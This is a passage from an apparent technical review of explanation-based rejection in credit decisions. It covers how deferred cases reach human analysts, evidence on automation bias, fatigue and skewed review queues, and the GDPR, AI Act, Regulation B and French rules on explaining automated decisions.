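Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on high-quality ratings. They argue that such ratings are necessary when the stakes are high and should be easy to get, because experts have to oversee the machine's decisions anyway. Expecting them to be easy to get is a little optimistic, because an analyst who oversees loans records whether she agrees with a decision, and rating the explanation is an extra task, though a shorter one than deciding the case.

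They also describe ULER as needing fewer than 1,000 annotations. That fits the soccer study, which had about 500 explanations available for training, counting each explanation once even though several people rated it. But several of the simulated tests used about 1,400.

Another limit is that all the tests used tables of features, so there is no evidence yet that the method works for text or images. The paper says that data with many more features would probably require more ratings, and suggests summarising the explanations with a large pretrained network, as PASTA does.

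A more serious gap is that nobody in these tests made a decision. The fans rated explanations but didn't take over the rejected cases, and the simulated tests involved no people. The results therefore don't show whether the doctor in the skin lesion example would order fewer needless examinations if the system withheld its badly explained advice. To find out, a hospital could compare doctors who use REX with doctors whose system withholds advice on the same number of cases, chosen at random. If both groups made equally good decisions, REX would be no better than withholding advice at random.

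No independent group appears to have repeated the tests. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) cites ULER but calls it "a related but distinct setting". It describes ULER as rejecting explanations rather than predictions, although ULER withholds both. The paper's own method explains why a linear model declined to decide a case by finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees this outcome, whatever the other facts are. For a loan application, these might be the applicant's income and debts.

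Fernandes and Rocha also suggest, as future work, building rejection into the explainer. Some explainers fit a simple model to imitate a complex one, and the simple model could give no explanation for cases where it is too uncertain. This would prevent some misleading explanations without anyone having to rate them.

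## Handing rejected cases to a person

In the tests of REX, no person decided the rejected cases. In a bank, an analyst would decide them, and handing them to her helps only if she decides better than the predictor would have or gives the applicant a better reason. Her ability to do either depends partly on what the bank shows her.

### What the analyst sees

Suppose REX rejects the loan refusal whose explanation lists the weekday first. The bank could hand the case over in four ways.

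| The analyst sees the file and... | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | She forms her own view | She loses a prediction that is probably right |
| the prediction | She can use it as a second opinion | She may copy it and then look for reasons |
| the prediction and the explanation, with a warning | She can see what went wrong and report it | The explanation may sway her despite the warning |
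| the reason for the rejection | She knows what to check | She may assume that the prediction is wrong |

Stradiotti and colleagues chose the first option for REX. Calibrated Explanations, a software package that explains predictions and estimates their uncertainty, lets users choose. Its *Reject Policy Guide* describes three main policies. ONLY_ACCEPTED leaves out the rejected cases, as REX does. FLAG returns every case and marks the rejected ones, which resembles the third row of the table. ONLY_REJECTED returns just the rejected cases, so that staff can build a review queue.

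The package rejects uncertain cases. It finds which outcomes can't be ruled out at a chosen confidence level, and accepts the case if exactly one remains. It labels the case ambiguous if both "repays" and "defaults" remain, and novel if neither does. The bank could pass that label on to the analyst. The package doesn't assess the quality of explanations, so the bank would have to add REX's result itself.

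A message stating only that the system has deferred would work better when the prediction is uncertain than when its explanation is poor. An analyst who reads it will probably assume that the model was unsure, but in the loan example it was 90 per cent confident. She might then approve an applicant who will default.

### What people do when a model defers

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) reported the main experiment on these messages in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that the model had deferred, 20 with each of four messages. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

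| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from averages in the paper. Telling people that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Showing them the model's prediction did harm. Compared with no message, it raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs that the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. People and the model tended to do badly on the same photographs, so people were most easily influenced where the model was wrong.

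These results don't support hiding the prediction in explanation-based rejection. If showing a correct prediction raises accuracy by 5.1 points and showing a wrong one lowers it by 8.7, showing predictions improves accuracy overall when the model is right on more than 63 per cent of the deferred cases. An error-based rejector may well defer cases on which the model is right less often than that. REX rejects cases whose predictions are mostly right, and if 90 per cent are right, the same effects would raise accuracy by nearly 4 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people would already agree with many of the correct predictions. It would also come from people copying the prediction, which doesn't improve the reasons for their decisions.

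Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise, although two specialists who took the same survey also did better when they knew that the model had deferred. Hemmer and colleagues (2023), whose study is discussed in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024), found that people's results improved even when they weren't told that the model had deferred, but that model chose cases on which people outperform it, and REX doesn't choose cases that way.

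### Explaining the rejection

An analyst who knows why REX rejected a case can go straight to the problem. Research on explaining rejections began with error-based rejectors. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led the system to accept the case. The method works for one family of models, which classify a case by comparing it with stored typical examples.

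*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, by Artelt, Visser and Hammer, removed that restriction. Their method makes many altered copies of a rejected case and records which ones the system also rejects. It then fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree shows which features mattered most for the rejection, and the method can also search it for a counterfactual. *Even if*, by Artelt and Hammer (2022), proposed semifactuals, which describe changes that would have made no difference. For example, the system would have rejected the application even if the applicant had earned $30,000.

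To test the decision-tree method, the researchers added noise to 30 per cent of the features and explained the rejections that the noise caused. A good explanation should name the noisy features. Across four datasets and three types of model, the lists of important features included between 18 and 58 per cent of the noisy features on average, and the counterfactuals included between 4 and 50 per cent. An analyst who checked only the features named in the explanation would often miss some of the noisy ones. The researchers did not test whether the explanations help people, and they call for a user study.

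Applying the decision-tree method to REX would be slow if every altered application needed eleven new runs of the explainer. A faster version would alter the relevance scores directly and run REX's classifier on each altered list. The analyst might then read that REX would have accepted the explanation if the weekday's score had been −0.10 instead of −0.45. She would know what to investigate, but not whether the predictor or the explainer is at fault.

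### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The bank would have a reason to show the analyst even a bad explanation if explanations helped people spot wrong predictions. Research before 2025 gave mixed answers on whether they do. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several studies in which explanations made people more accurate or helped them rely on AI appropriately, and others that disagreed about which style worked. In a 2023 stock-trading experiment, people relied too much on confident but wrong advice, and more so when the explanation used similar past examples than when it used features or rules.

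Two experiments from 2026 suggest that explanations mostly make people agree with an AI more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed an AI's predictions more when they came with a neutrally written explanation. The effect seemed to weaken for the most persuasively written explanations, which people may have found unconvincing.

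*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separated good advice from bad. The AI was right in 75 per cent of trials, and the displays ranged from plain advice to more detailed versions.

| | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that people followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice that people overrode | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct final decisions | about 62% | about 67% |

The last row follows from the other two. People became more accurate because they followed more of the advice and most of it was right, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. If they had accepted all of it, they would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Judged by accuracy alone, the richest display would therefore seem to improve people's judgment.

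Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Loan analysts are in a similar position, because a borrower may take years to default and analysts never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

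*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. People also became more confident. Rewarding accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it. An analyst who sees the prediction might therefore decide at once when she would otherwise have asked for another payslip.

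A sensible compromise is for the analyst to record her decision and reasons before she sees the prediction. If her decision differs from the prediction, she or a colleague reviews the case again. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments is more accurate than having people decide with AI advice. The bank would still benefit from the predictor's accuracy, but the prediction would not shape the analyst's reasons. She could see the bad explanation last and still use it to report a fault. No experiment described here has tested this sequence on cases rejected for their explanations.

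### Measuring the effect of deferral

A system that defers some cases to people can look successful because its model does well on the cases it keeps, even if people do badly on the rest. Palomba and colleagues therefore ask what would have happened if the model had decided the deferred cases. They give two methods, and which one applies depends on whether the model's predictions for those cases are available.

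When rejected cases go to a person, the change in accuracy on those cases is the person's accuracy minus the model's. Suppose a bank's system hands 100 of 1,000 applications to an analyst, who is right on 80 of them where the model would have been right on 90. Accuracy falls by 10 points on those 100 applications, but by only 1 point over all 1,000. The overall change equals the change on the rejected cases multiplied by the share of cases rejected, so a large effect on the rejected cases can look trivial in the overall figure.

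REX suits this method if the bank stores the predictions it withholds. But a stored prediction can't show how an applicant would have reacted to an automated refusal, such as whether she would have understood it or appealed. To study these reactions, the bank needs the other method, regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below the threshold.

Suppose REX's scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.50. Six months after each decision, the bank asks applicants what mainly determined the outcome and checks their answers against the file. The results in the table are invented.

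| REX score | Who decided | Applicants who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.40 | Analyst | 66% |
| 0.40–0.50 | Analyst | 70% |
| 0.50–0.60 | System | 62% |
| 0.60–0.70 | System | 66% |

The 8-point difference between the two middle rows reflects their scores as well as deferral, because understanding rises with the score by 4 points per band on both sides of the threshold. Extending each line to the threshold gives 72 per cent for the analyst and 60 per cent for the system, so deferral helps by an estimated 12 points for applicants whose explanations score about 0.50.

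This estimate assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. That assumption could fail if staff rerun SHAP on borderline cases until they pass, since the cases just above the threshold would then include those that somebody wanted to push through. An unusually large number of cases at 0.51 would be a warning sign, and Palomba and colleagues recommend checking for one. They also suggest checking that facts fixed before the decision, such as income, don't jump at the threshold, and that outcomes don't jump at a fake threshold such as 0.40. Their own estimates for a dataset of galaxy photographs failed the fake-threshold check.

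They also warn that reviewers may try harder because they know a case is deferred. If a bank tells its analysts which cases are deferred, some of the 12 points could come from this extra effort, and the figure might shrink once deferral became routine.

To use the method for explanation-based rejection, the bank would need to store every REX score, keep the threshold fixed and measure the same outcomes on both sides of it. Anyone who grades the reasons given to applicants shouldn't know whether a person or the system supplied them. KernelSHAP's random sampling helps the method, because chance partly decides which side of the threshold a borderline case falls on.

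The method also needs a lot of data. A simple comparison needs about 250 cases in each group to detect a difference of 12 points around these percentages, and fitting lines on both sides requires roughly four times as many. Many of Palomba and colleagues' estimates at the threshold were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which they attribute partly to small test sets. An effect measured at 0.50 is also weak evidence about explanations that score 0.10, which may be the ones where a person helps most. The bank could learn about those by using different thresholds in different branches.

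Once the bank knows the effects on accuracy and on reasons, it can put them into the earlier break-even calculation.

### Reviewers who approve everything

An analyst who sees the prediction may simply confirm it, and her agreement rate won't show whether she did. If the predictor is right on 90 of 100 rejected cases, a perfect analyst agrees with it 90 times, and one who confirms every prediction without opening the file agrees 100 times. A few real disagreements either way could hide that difference.

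A better measure is how often the reviewer changes her mind when her first decision differs from the prediction, counted separately for right and wrong predictions. *Beyond AI advice* measures reliance this way. The bank can also add to her queue old cases that it knows the predictor got wrong, and count how many she catches. When she disagrees with a prediction, the bank can ask whether she thinks it is wrong or needs more information, two of the answers Sun offered people in a fact-checking experiment.

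Activity logs are a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, an analyst may open every document in the file and never check whether the weekday changed the decision.

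### Overload and fatigue

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session.

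Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers to her less when her accuracy drops. It beat ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, though all the experts were simulated. It would be an odd remedy for REX, because when the analyst got tired, the bank would issue explanations it had decided nobody should receive. The system also needs prompt feedback, which lenders rarely get. A bank would do better to limit the queue and leave the remaining cases for the next day.

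The bank can detect fatigue by planting similar test cases early and late in a shift and comparing the results. Shorter written reasons towards the end of the day would be another sign of fatigue, and would matter even if the decisions stayed accurate.

### When a skewed queue distorts judgment

A rejector also determines what mixture of cases a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that this can make the person biased as well as the model. Models tend to be less confident about categories that were rare in training, so they defer those cases more often. In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.2 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three deferral methods passed about a tenth of all cases to a person, these included between 38 and 48 per cent of the cases with a collapsed lung.

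The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, without giving them feedback. One group saw equal numbers of each kind. In the other two groups, 90 per cent of the images were of one kind.

| Images the group saw | Accuracy on smooth images | Accuracy on non-smooth images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
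| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 64% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the others. People did worse on whichever kind of image they saw more often. With both kinds weighted equally, the three groups were about equally accurate. The skewed groups made more mistakes overall because most of their images were the kind they were worse at.

The opposite happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare dangerous objects. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. In the skewed groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is tentative.

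The study concerned error-based deferral and kinds of image, not social groups. But REX could produce a skewed queue too. If the weekday mostly appears in explanations of refusals, nearly every case the analyst receives will be one that the predictor would have refused, and most of those refusals would have been correct. An analyst who expects to approve half of the cases may start approving people who will default. The bank can check for this by comparing her accuracy on the same planted cases in balanced and skewed queues. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mixture may be uneven, which would be easy to do, but they have not yet tested whether it helps.

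### Rejections concentrated in one group

Deferral can reduce mistakes on average while harming some of the people it affects. Suppose REX rejects the predictions for 80 salaried and 20 self-employed applicants, and the predictor would have misjudged 10 per cent of each group. The bank's analyst misjudges 5 per cent of the salaried applicants and 25 per cent of the self-employed. Total mistakes fall from ten to nine, but mistakes about self-employed applicants rise from two to five.

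Palomba and colleagues found a possible case of this in a set of chest X-rays. When the system deferred 20 per cent of cases, people were 21 points more accurate on them than the model. The gain was 26 points for men, but for women it was smaller and not statistically significant. The authors conclude that deferral benefited men but not women. That conclusion is too strong, because the test set probably contained fewer than 100 deferred women, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the effect is zero.

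A bank should compare rejection rates, waiting times and the effect of deferral across groups. A high rejection rate could mean that the predictor handles a group badly and that those applicants most need a person. It becomes a problem when they wait longer without getting better decisions or reasons.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms.

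1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that they can't do what the policies ask of them.
3. So the policies offer false reassurance, and help agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

Working conditions add to the difficulty. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

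Some people can learn when to trust an AI. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag had people answer selected questions with an AI's help, see whether they or the AI had been right, and write down a lesson about when to trust it. About half of the participants worked out where the AI made mistakes, and their results improved. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee AI, but a policy that relies on such training would still need a way to identify the people it had worked for.

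Another reply is that people do a different task under deferral. Green's evidence is about people checking an algorithm's output. An analyst who receives only the file has no output to check, and people decided loans before banks had predictors. This is an advantage of withholding everything, as REX does, but it doesn't answer the third step. A bank might keep using a predictor that relies on the weekday because it can point to the analysts who handle the worst cases, even though every accepted decision still comes from that predictor.

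*READY or Not* (2026) responds more practically, with a method for testing AI agents before companies deploy them. The method treats the reviewers' success rate as something to measure, or at least to state as an assumption. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The paper accepts Green's doubts and treats whether human review works as depending on the particular reviewers, cases and workload.

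Green similarly proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm. For a bank using REX, the evidence would include how many planted errors its analysts catch, how their accuracy changes over a shift, and whether independent graders prefer the analysts' reasons to the ones REX rejected.

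## What the law requires when a decision cannot be explained

A bank whose analysts catch every planted error can still break the law, because there are separate legal rules about automated decisions and the reasons people receive for them. In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers refusals of credit. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 on algorithms that public bodies use.

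A legal duty of explanation-based rejection would require a person to take over a decision because its explanation is missing or bad. The table separates this duty from the more common duties to explain a decision or to involve a person.

| Rule | Explanation | Human involvement | Human involvement because an explanation is missing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)** | Yes, on request | No | No | In force |
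| **GDPR, Article 22** | Only as a safeguard | Yes | No | In force |
| **AI Act, Article 14** | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | People must be able to oversee the system | No | Applies to credit scoring from December 2027 |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | Yes, on request | No | No | Applies on paper, with large gaps |
| **Equal Credit Opportunity Act** | Yes | No | No | In force |
| **French decision 2018-765 DC** | Yes | Yes, on appeal | Yes, for public bodies | In force |

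### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, usually known as SCHUFA), which concerned a refused loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person never objects.

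The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Whichever one the bank relies on, the applicant can give her side, contest the refusal and ask for a person to step in. She has these rights however good the explanation is. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 and make the contract exception easier to use, but the wording described here is the one the Court interpreted.

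SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. The company told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. According to a case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a bank employee had made the final refusal.

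The Court nevertheless treated the score itself as an automated decision, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain anything. SCHUFA would have said that it had not made the decision, and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling concerns a score that one company sends to another, so a bank with its own predictor could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it. But the court's reasoning makes it risky to count an officer's signature as human involvement. Under the guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, that involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. An analyst who decides from the file alone, as under REX, should meet that standard, but one who sees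 the prediction and confirms it every time may not.

### What the Court counts as an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The CJEU settled what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

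An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the formula, the value she scored on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU took a different approach:

- a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every step;
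- the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how;
- it may be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

The last form of explanation is close to a counterfactual, which a list of SHAP scores doesn't provide. To tell the loan applicant what would have happened on another day, the bank has to rerun the predictor with the day changed.

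The Court held that a company can't avoid explaining a decision because its calculations are complicated. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access where a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

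The company must describe what it "actually applied", so the law requires its explanation to be faithful. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result, including why that result differed from the one it had given CK. The explanation must be easy to understand, but the ruling doesn't require it to be plausible. If the weekday lowered the applicant's score, the bank has to tell her so, even if she doesn't find that reason sensible.

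A company that can't explain a result would breach Article 15 if it failed to answer a valid request. It could avoid this by using a simpler predictor, finding a better explainer or deferring the decision to a person, but the ruling does not require it to defer.

### The AI Act's postponed rules

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. A bank could meet this requirement without having a person decide every case and without withholding predictions whose explanations are poor.

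Article 14 does not yet apply to lenders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for a group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses.

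The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a loan officer makes the decision with the system's help. But it applies only where no other EU law already gives the person that right.

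Article 86 may not help anyone refused a loan in December 2026, because the rules that the Omnibus postponed include those that classify systems as high-risk. A lender can therefore argue that its predictor is not yet high-risk in law. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. An Austrian government guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer Manual* (2025), had already given that date for Article 86.

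The amended Article 111 creates another gap. It exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they were already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installed its predictor in 2025 could rely on this exemption even after December 2027. The regulation does not make clear whether retraining the predictor on new loans would count as a significant change.

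In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumers' organisation BEUC argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to Article 86, because both rights to an explanation exist so that people can challenge decisions. That is a good argument for requiring faithful explanations under both laws. BEUC also relies on the shared word "meaningful", which is weaker support because Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision rather than the logic involved. BEUC wants guidelines under which companies would explain decisions without being asked, and give reasons if they think they owe no explanation.

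A third EU law is more useful to borrowers. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. These give consumers a right to a clear explanation and a human review whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing isn't the sole basis for the decision. Consumers again have to ask for these, but the right doesn't depend on how good the first explanation was.

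### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify her of the decision. The lender must include the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires a person to take part in the decision.

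The official commentary on Regulation B sets out how this works for scoring systems:

- the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored;
- the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason;
- it must disclose the real reason even if the applicant may not see what that has to do with creditworthiness;
- it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

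The commentary gives the age of a car as an example of a puzzling but real reason. So a notice that gave "day of application" as the main reason could satisfy the rule on reasons if the predictor did use the weekday. The American rule, like the CJEU's standard, is about accuracy. A loan officer's opinion that the weekday is a silly reason doesn't affect whether the bank must disclose it.

The accuracy requirement still leaves a bank some choice, because the commentary accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons on a scorecard. The bank can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for debt. If all applicants average 35 and 27, she falls short by 15 points on income and 12 on debt, so income comes first. If those who just passed average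 25 and 24, she falls short by 5 and 9, so debt comes first. Either notice would be acceptable. For a simple additive scorecard, the first method gives the same result as SHAP with all applicants as the background. A bank should choose one comparison and keep to it, so that nobody can pick whichever reason sounds better.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once went further. Under its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and could not use an algorithm too complex for them to identify those reasons. They could use explainers that approximate a model only if they could check the approximation, which may be impossible for an opaque model. This was close to a ban on algorithms whose decisions lenders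 could not explain, though the bureau did not require them to pass the affected cases to a person.

In Circular 2023-03, the bureau applied the same idea to its sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. Lenders could not tick the nearest reason unless it reflected what the algorithm had used. If a lender cut somebody's credit limit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would be too vague. Under this guidance, a bank whose predictor relied on the day of the week could not have ticked "insufficient income" just because the form did not list the real reason.

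Both circulars were among the 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025 through the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the bureau held that even lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal is therefore little evidence that the bureau thought these two circulars had misread the law.

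The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complex models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases, including those under the Act. A court could reach the circulars' conclusions from the text of the law. But a lender can no longer look up the bureau's answer, and an applicant who sues can't present it as the agency's current view.

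### What NIST means by knowledge limits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. It is guidance, so lenders are not legally required to follow it. The principles are that a system should provide explanations, its users should be able to understand them, the explanations should accurately reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within its knowledge limits.

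Under the fourth principle, NIST describes two ways for a system to reach its limits. A system that identifies birds might receive a picture of an apple, which it was not designed to handle, or a picture of a bird too blurred to identify with confidence. The first case corresponds to novelty rejection and the second to ambiguity rejection. Neither case concerns the explanation, although the principle sounds like a basis for explanation-based rejection. Neither type of rejection would stop the refusal in the loan example.

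A false explanation would violate the third principle, and an incomprehensible one would violate the second. NIST does not prescribe withholding the prediction in either case. A bank could adopt that as its own policy, but it couldn't cite the knowledge-limits principle as the source.

### The French rule for public bodies

In 2018, the French parliament widened the range of individual decisions that public bodies could base solely on an algorithm. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French legislation complies with the constitution, upheld the change in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 because the law contained safeguards. The Council also explained the consequences of those safeguards.

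1. A public body must, on request, tell the person the main features of how it applied the algorithm. If it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, no individual decision may rest solely on that algorithm.
2. The body must understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. It therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.
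3. If she appeals to the body, it can't rely solely on the algorithm to decide the appeal.

The first two consequences come closer than anything else in these rules to "no explanation, no automated decision". If a city council offered hardship loans and could not explain its algorithm, an official would have to take part in each decision. A predictor would be revising its own rules if it retrained itself every night on new repayments with nobody checking the result, but not if the council trained it once and then left it alone.

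The French rule still differs from REX. It applies when an explanation is secret or impossible, so it doesn't cover a faithful explanation that lists the weekday. It also mainly excludes whole algorithms, while REX picks out individual cases. But the council using the algorithm owes each person an explanation, so an applicant could argue that it must not automate her case if it can't explain the decision to her, even if it can explain most others. The Constitutional Council did not decide that point.

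None of this binds a private bank. French banks are subject to the GDPR and the lending rules like banks elsewhere in the EU.

### One refusal under these rules

Suppose the bank's predictor refuses the loan applicant in December 2026, and the bank must give her reasons. Whether the explanation is lawful depends on what the predictor actually used, but REX also responds to what loan officers find sensible. The table assumes that REX imitates those officers well.

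| What the predictor used | What the explanation lists first | What REX probably does | Is the explanation accurate enough to send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | Income and debt | Accepts it | Yes |
| Income and debt | Weekday | Rejects it | No |
| Weekday | Weekday | Rejects it | Yes |
| Weekday | Income and debt | Often accepts it | No |

REX helps the bank comply in the second row, where the explainer's account of the predictor is wrong. Without REX, the bank would send the applicant a false reason, which would breach Regulation B and the CJEU's standard. Rerunning the predictor with a different weekday would also catch this mistake and would take less effort.

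In the third row, REX holds back an explanation that the bank could lawfully send. The duty to explain doesn't require an analyst to look at the case, though it may still be wise for the moral reasons discussed earlier. Other laws may restrict what data the predictor can use. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment describes a German provision that allowed scoring only with data demonstrably relevant to the probability being calculated, although the German court doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR. Even that provision might not rule out using the weekday, because it did help to predict repayment while the broker with risky customers was still sending in forms on Saturdays.

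The fourth row is the most dangerous for the bank, because the explanation looks normal and nobody there would have cause to question it. In the earlier example, where the explainer hid the weekday in 30 per cent of cases, at least two thirds of the false explanations passed the faithfulness test. At those rates, 1,000 refusals would produce at least 200 false notices, even if REX had learned its training labels perfectly.

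A lender that wants a rejector mainly for legal compliance should therefore put the accuracy of explanations ahead of their plausibility. It could test each explanation by changing the features the notice will mention, and the strongest features it omits, to check that the predictor responds as the notice implies. It should hold back every explanation that fails, even if it reads well. Regulation B requires reasons only for refusals and other adverse actions, so an American lender could skip this check for approvals. If 300 of 1,000 applications end in refusal and a quarter of those fail the check, analysts receive 75 cases.

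### What the applicant is owed after deferral

Deferral changes which reasons the bank has to give. Under the commentary on Regulation B, when a person makes the decision, the reasons must be ones that person actually reviewed. If the analyst sees only the file and refuses the loan because of income and debt, the bank can honestly give those reasons. If she sees the prediction, agrees with it and writes "income" because it sounds better than "Saturday", the notice omits a principal reason. The notice is then as inaccurate as one based on a false explanation from SHAP, and the error is harder to detect.

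The commentary also covers applications that a person refuses after a scoring system has neither approved nor refused them. The reasons given must come from both the score and the person's review. That rule was written for borderline scores. REX withholds even a clear prediction if its explanation is poor, so it isn't obvious what the score should contribute to the notice. A bank could argue that a prediction the analyst never saw played no part in the refusal, but it would need records showing that she never saw it.

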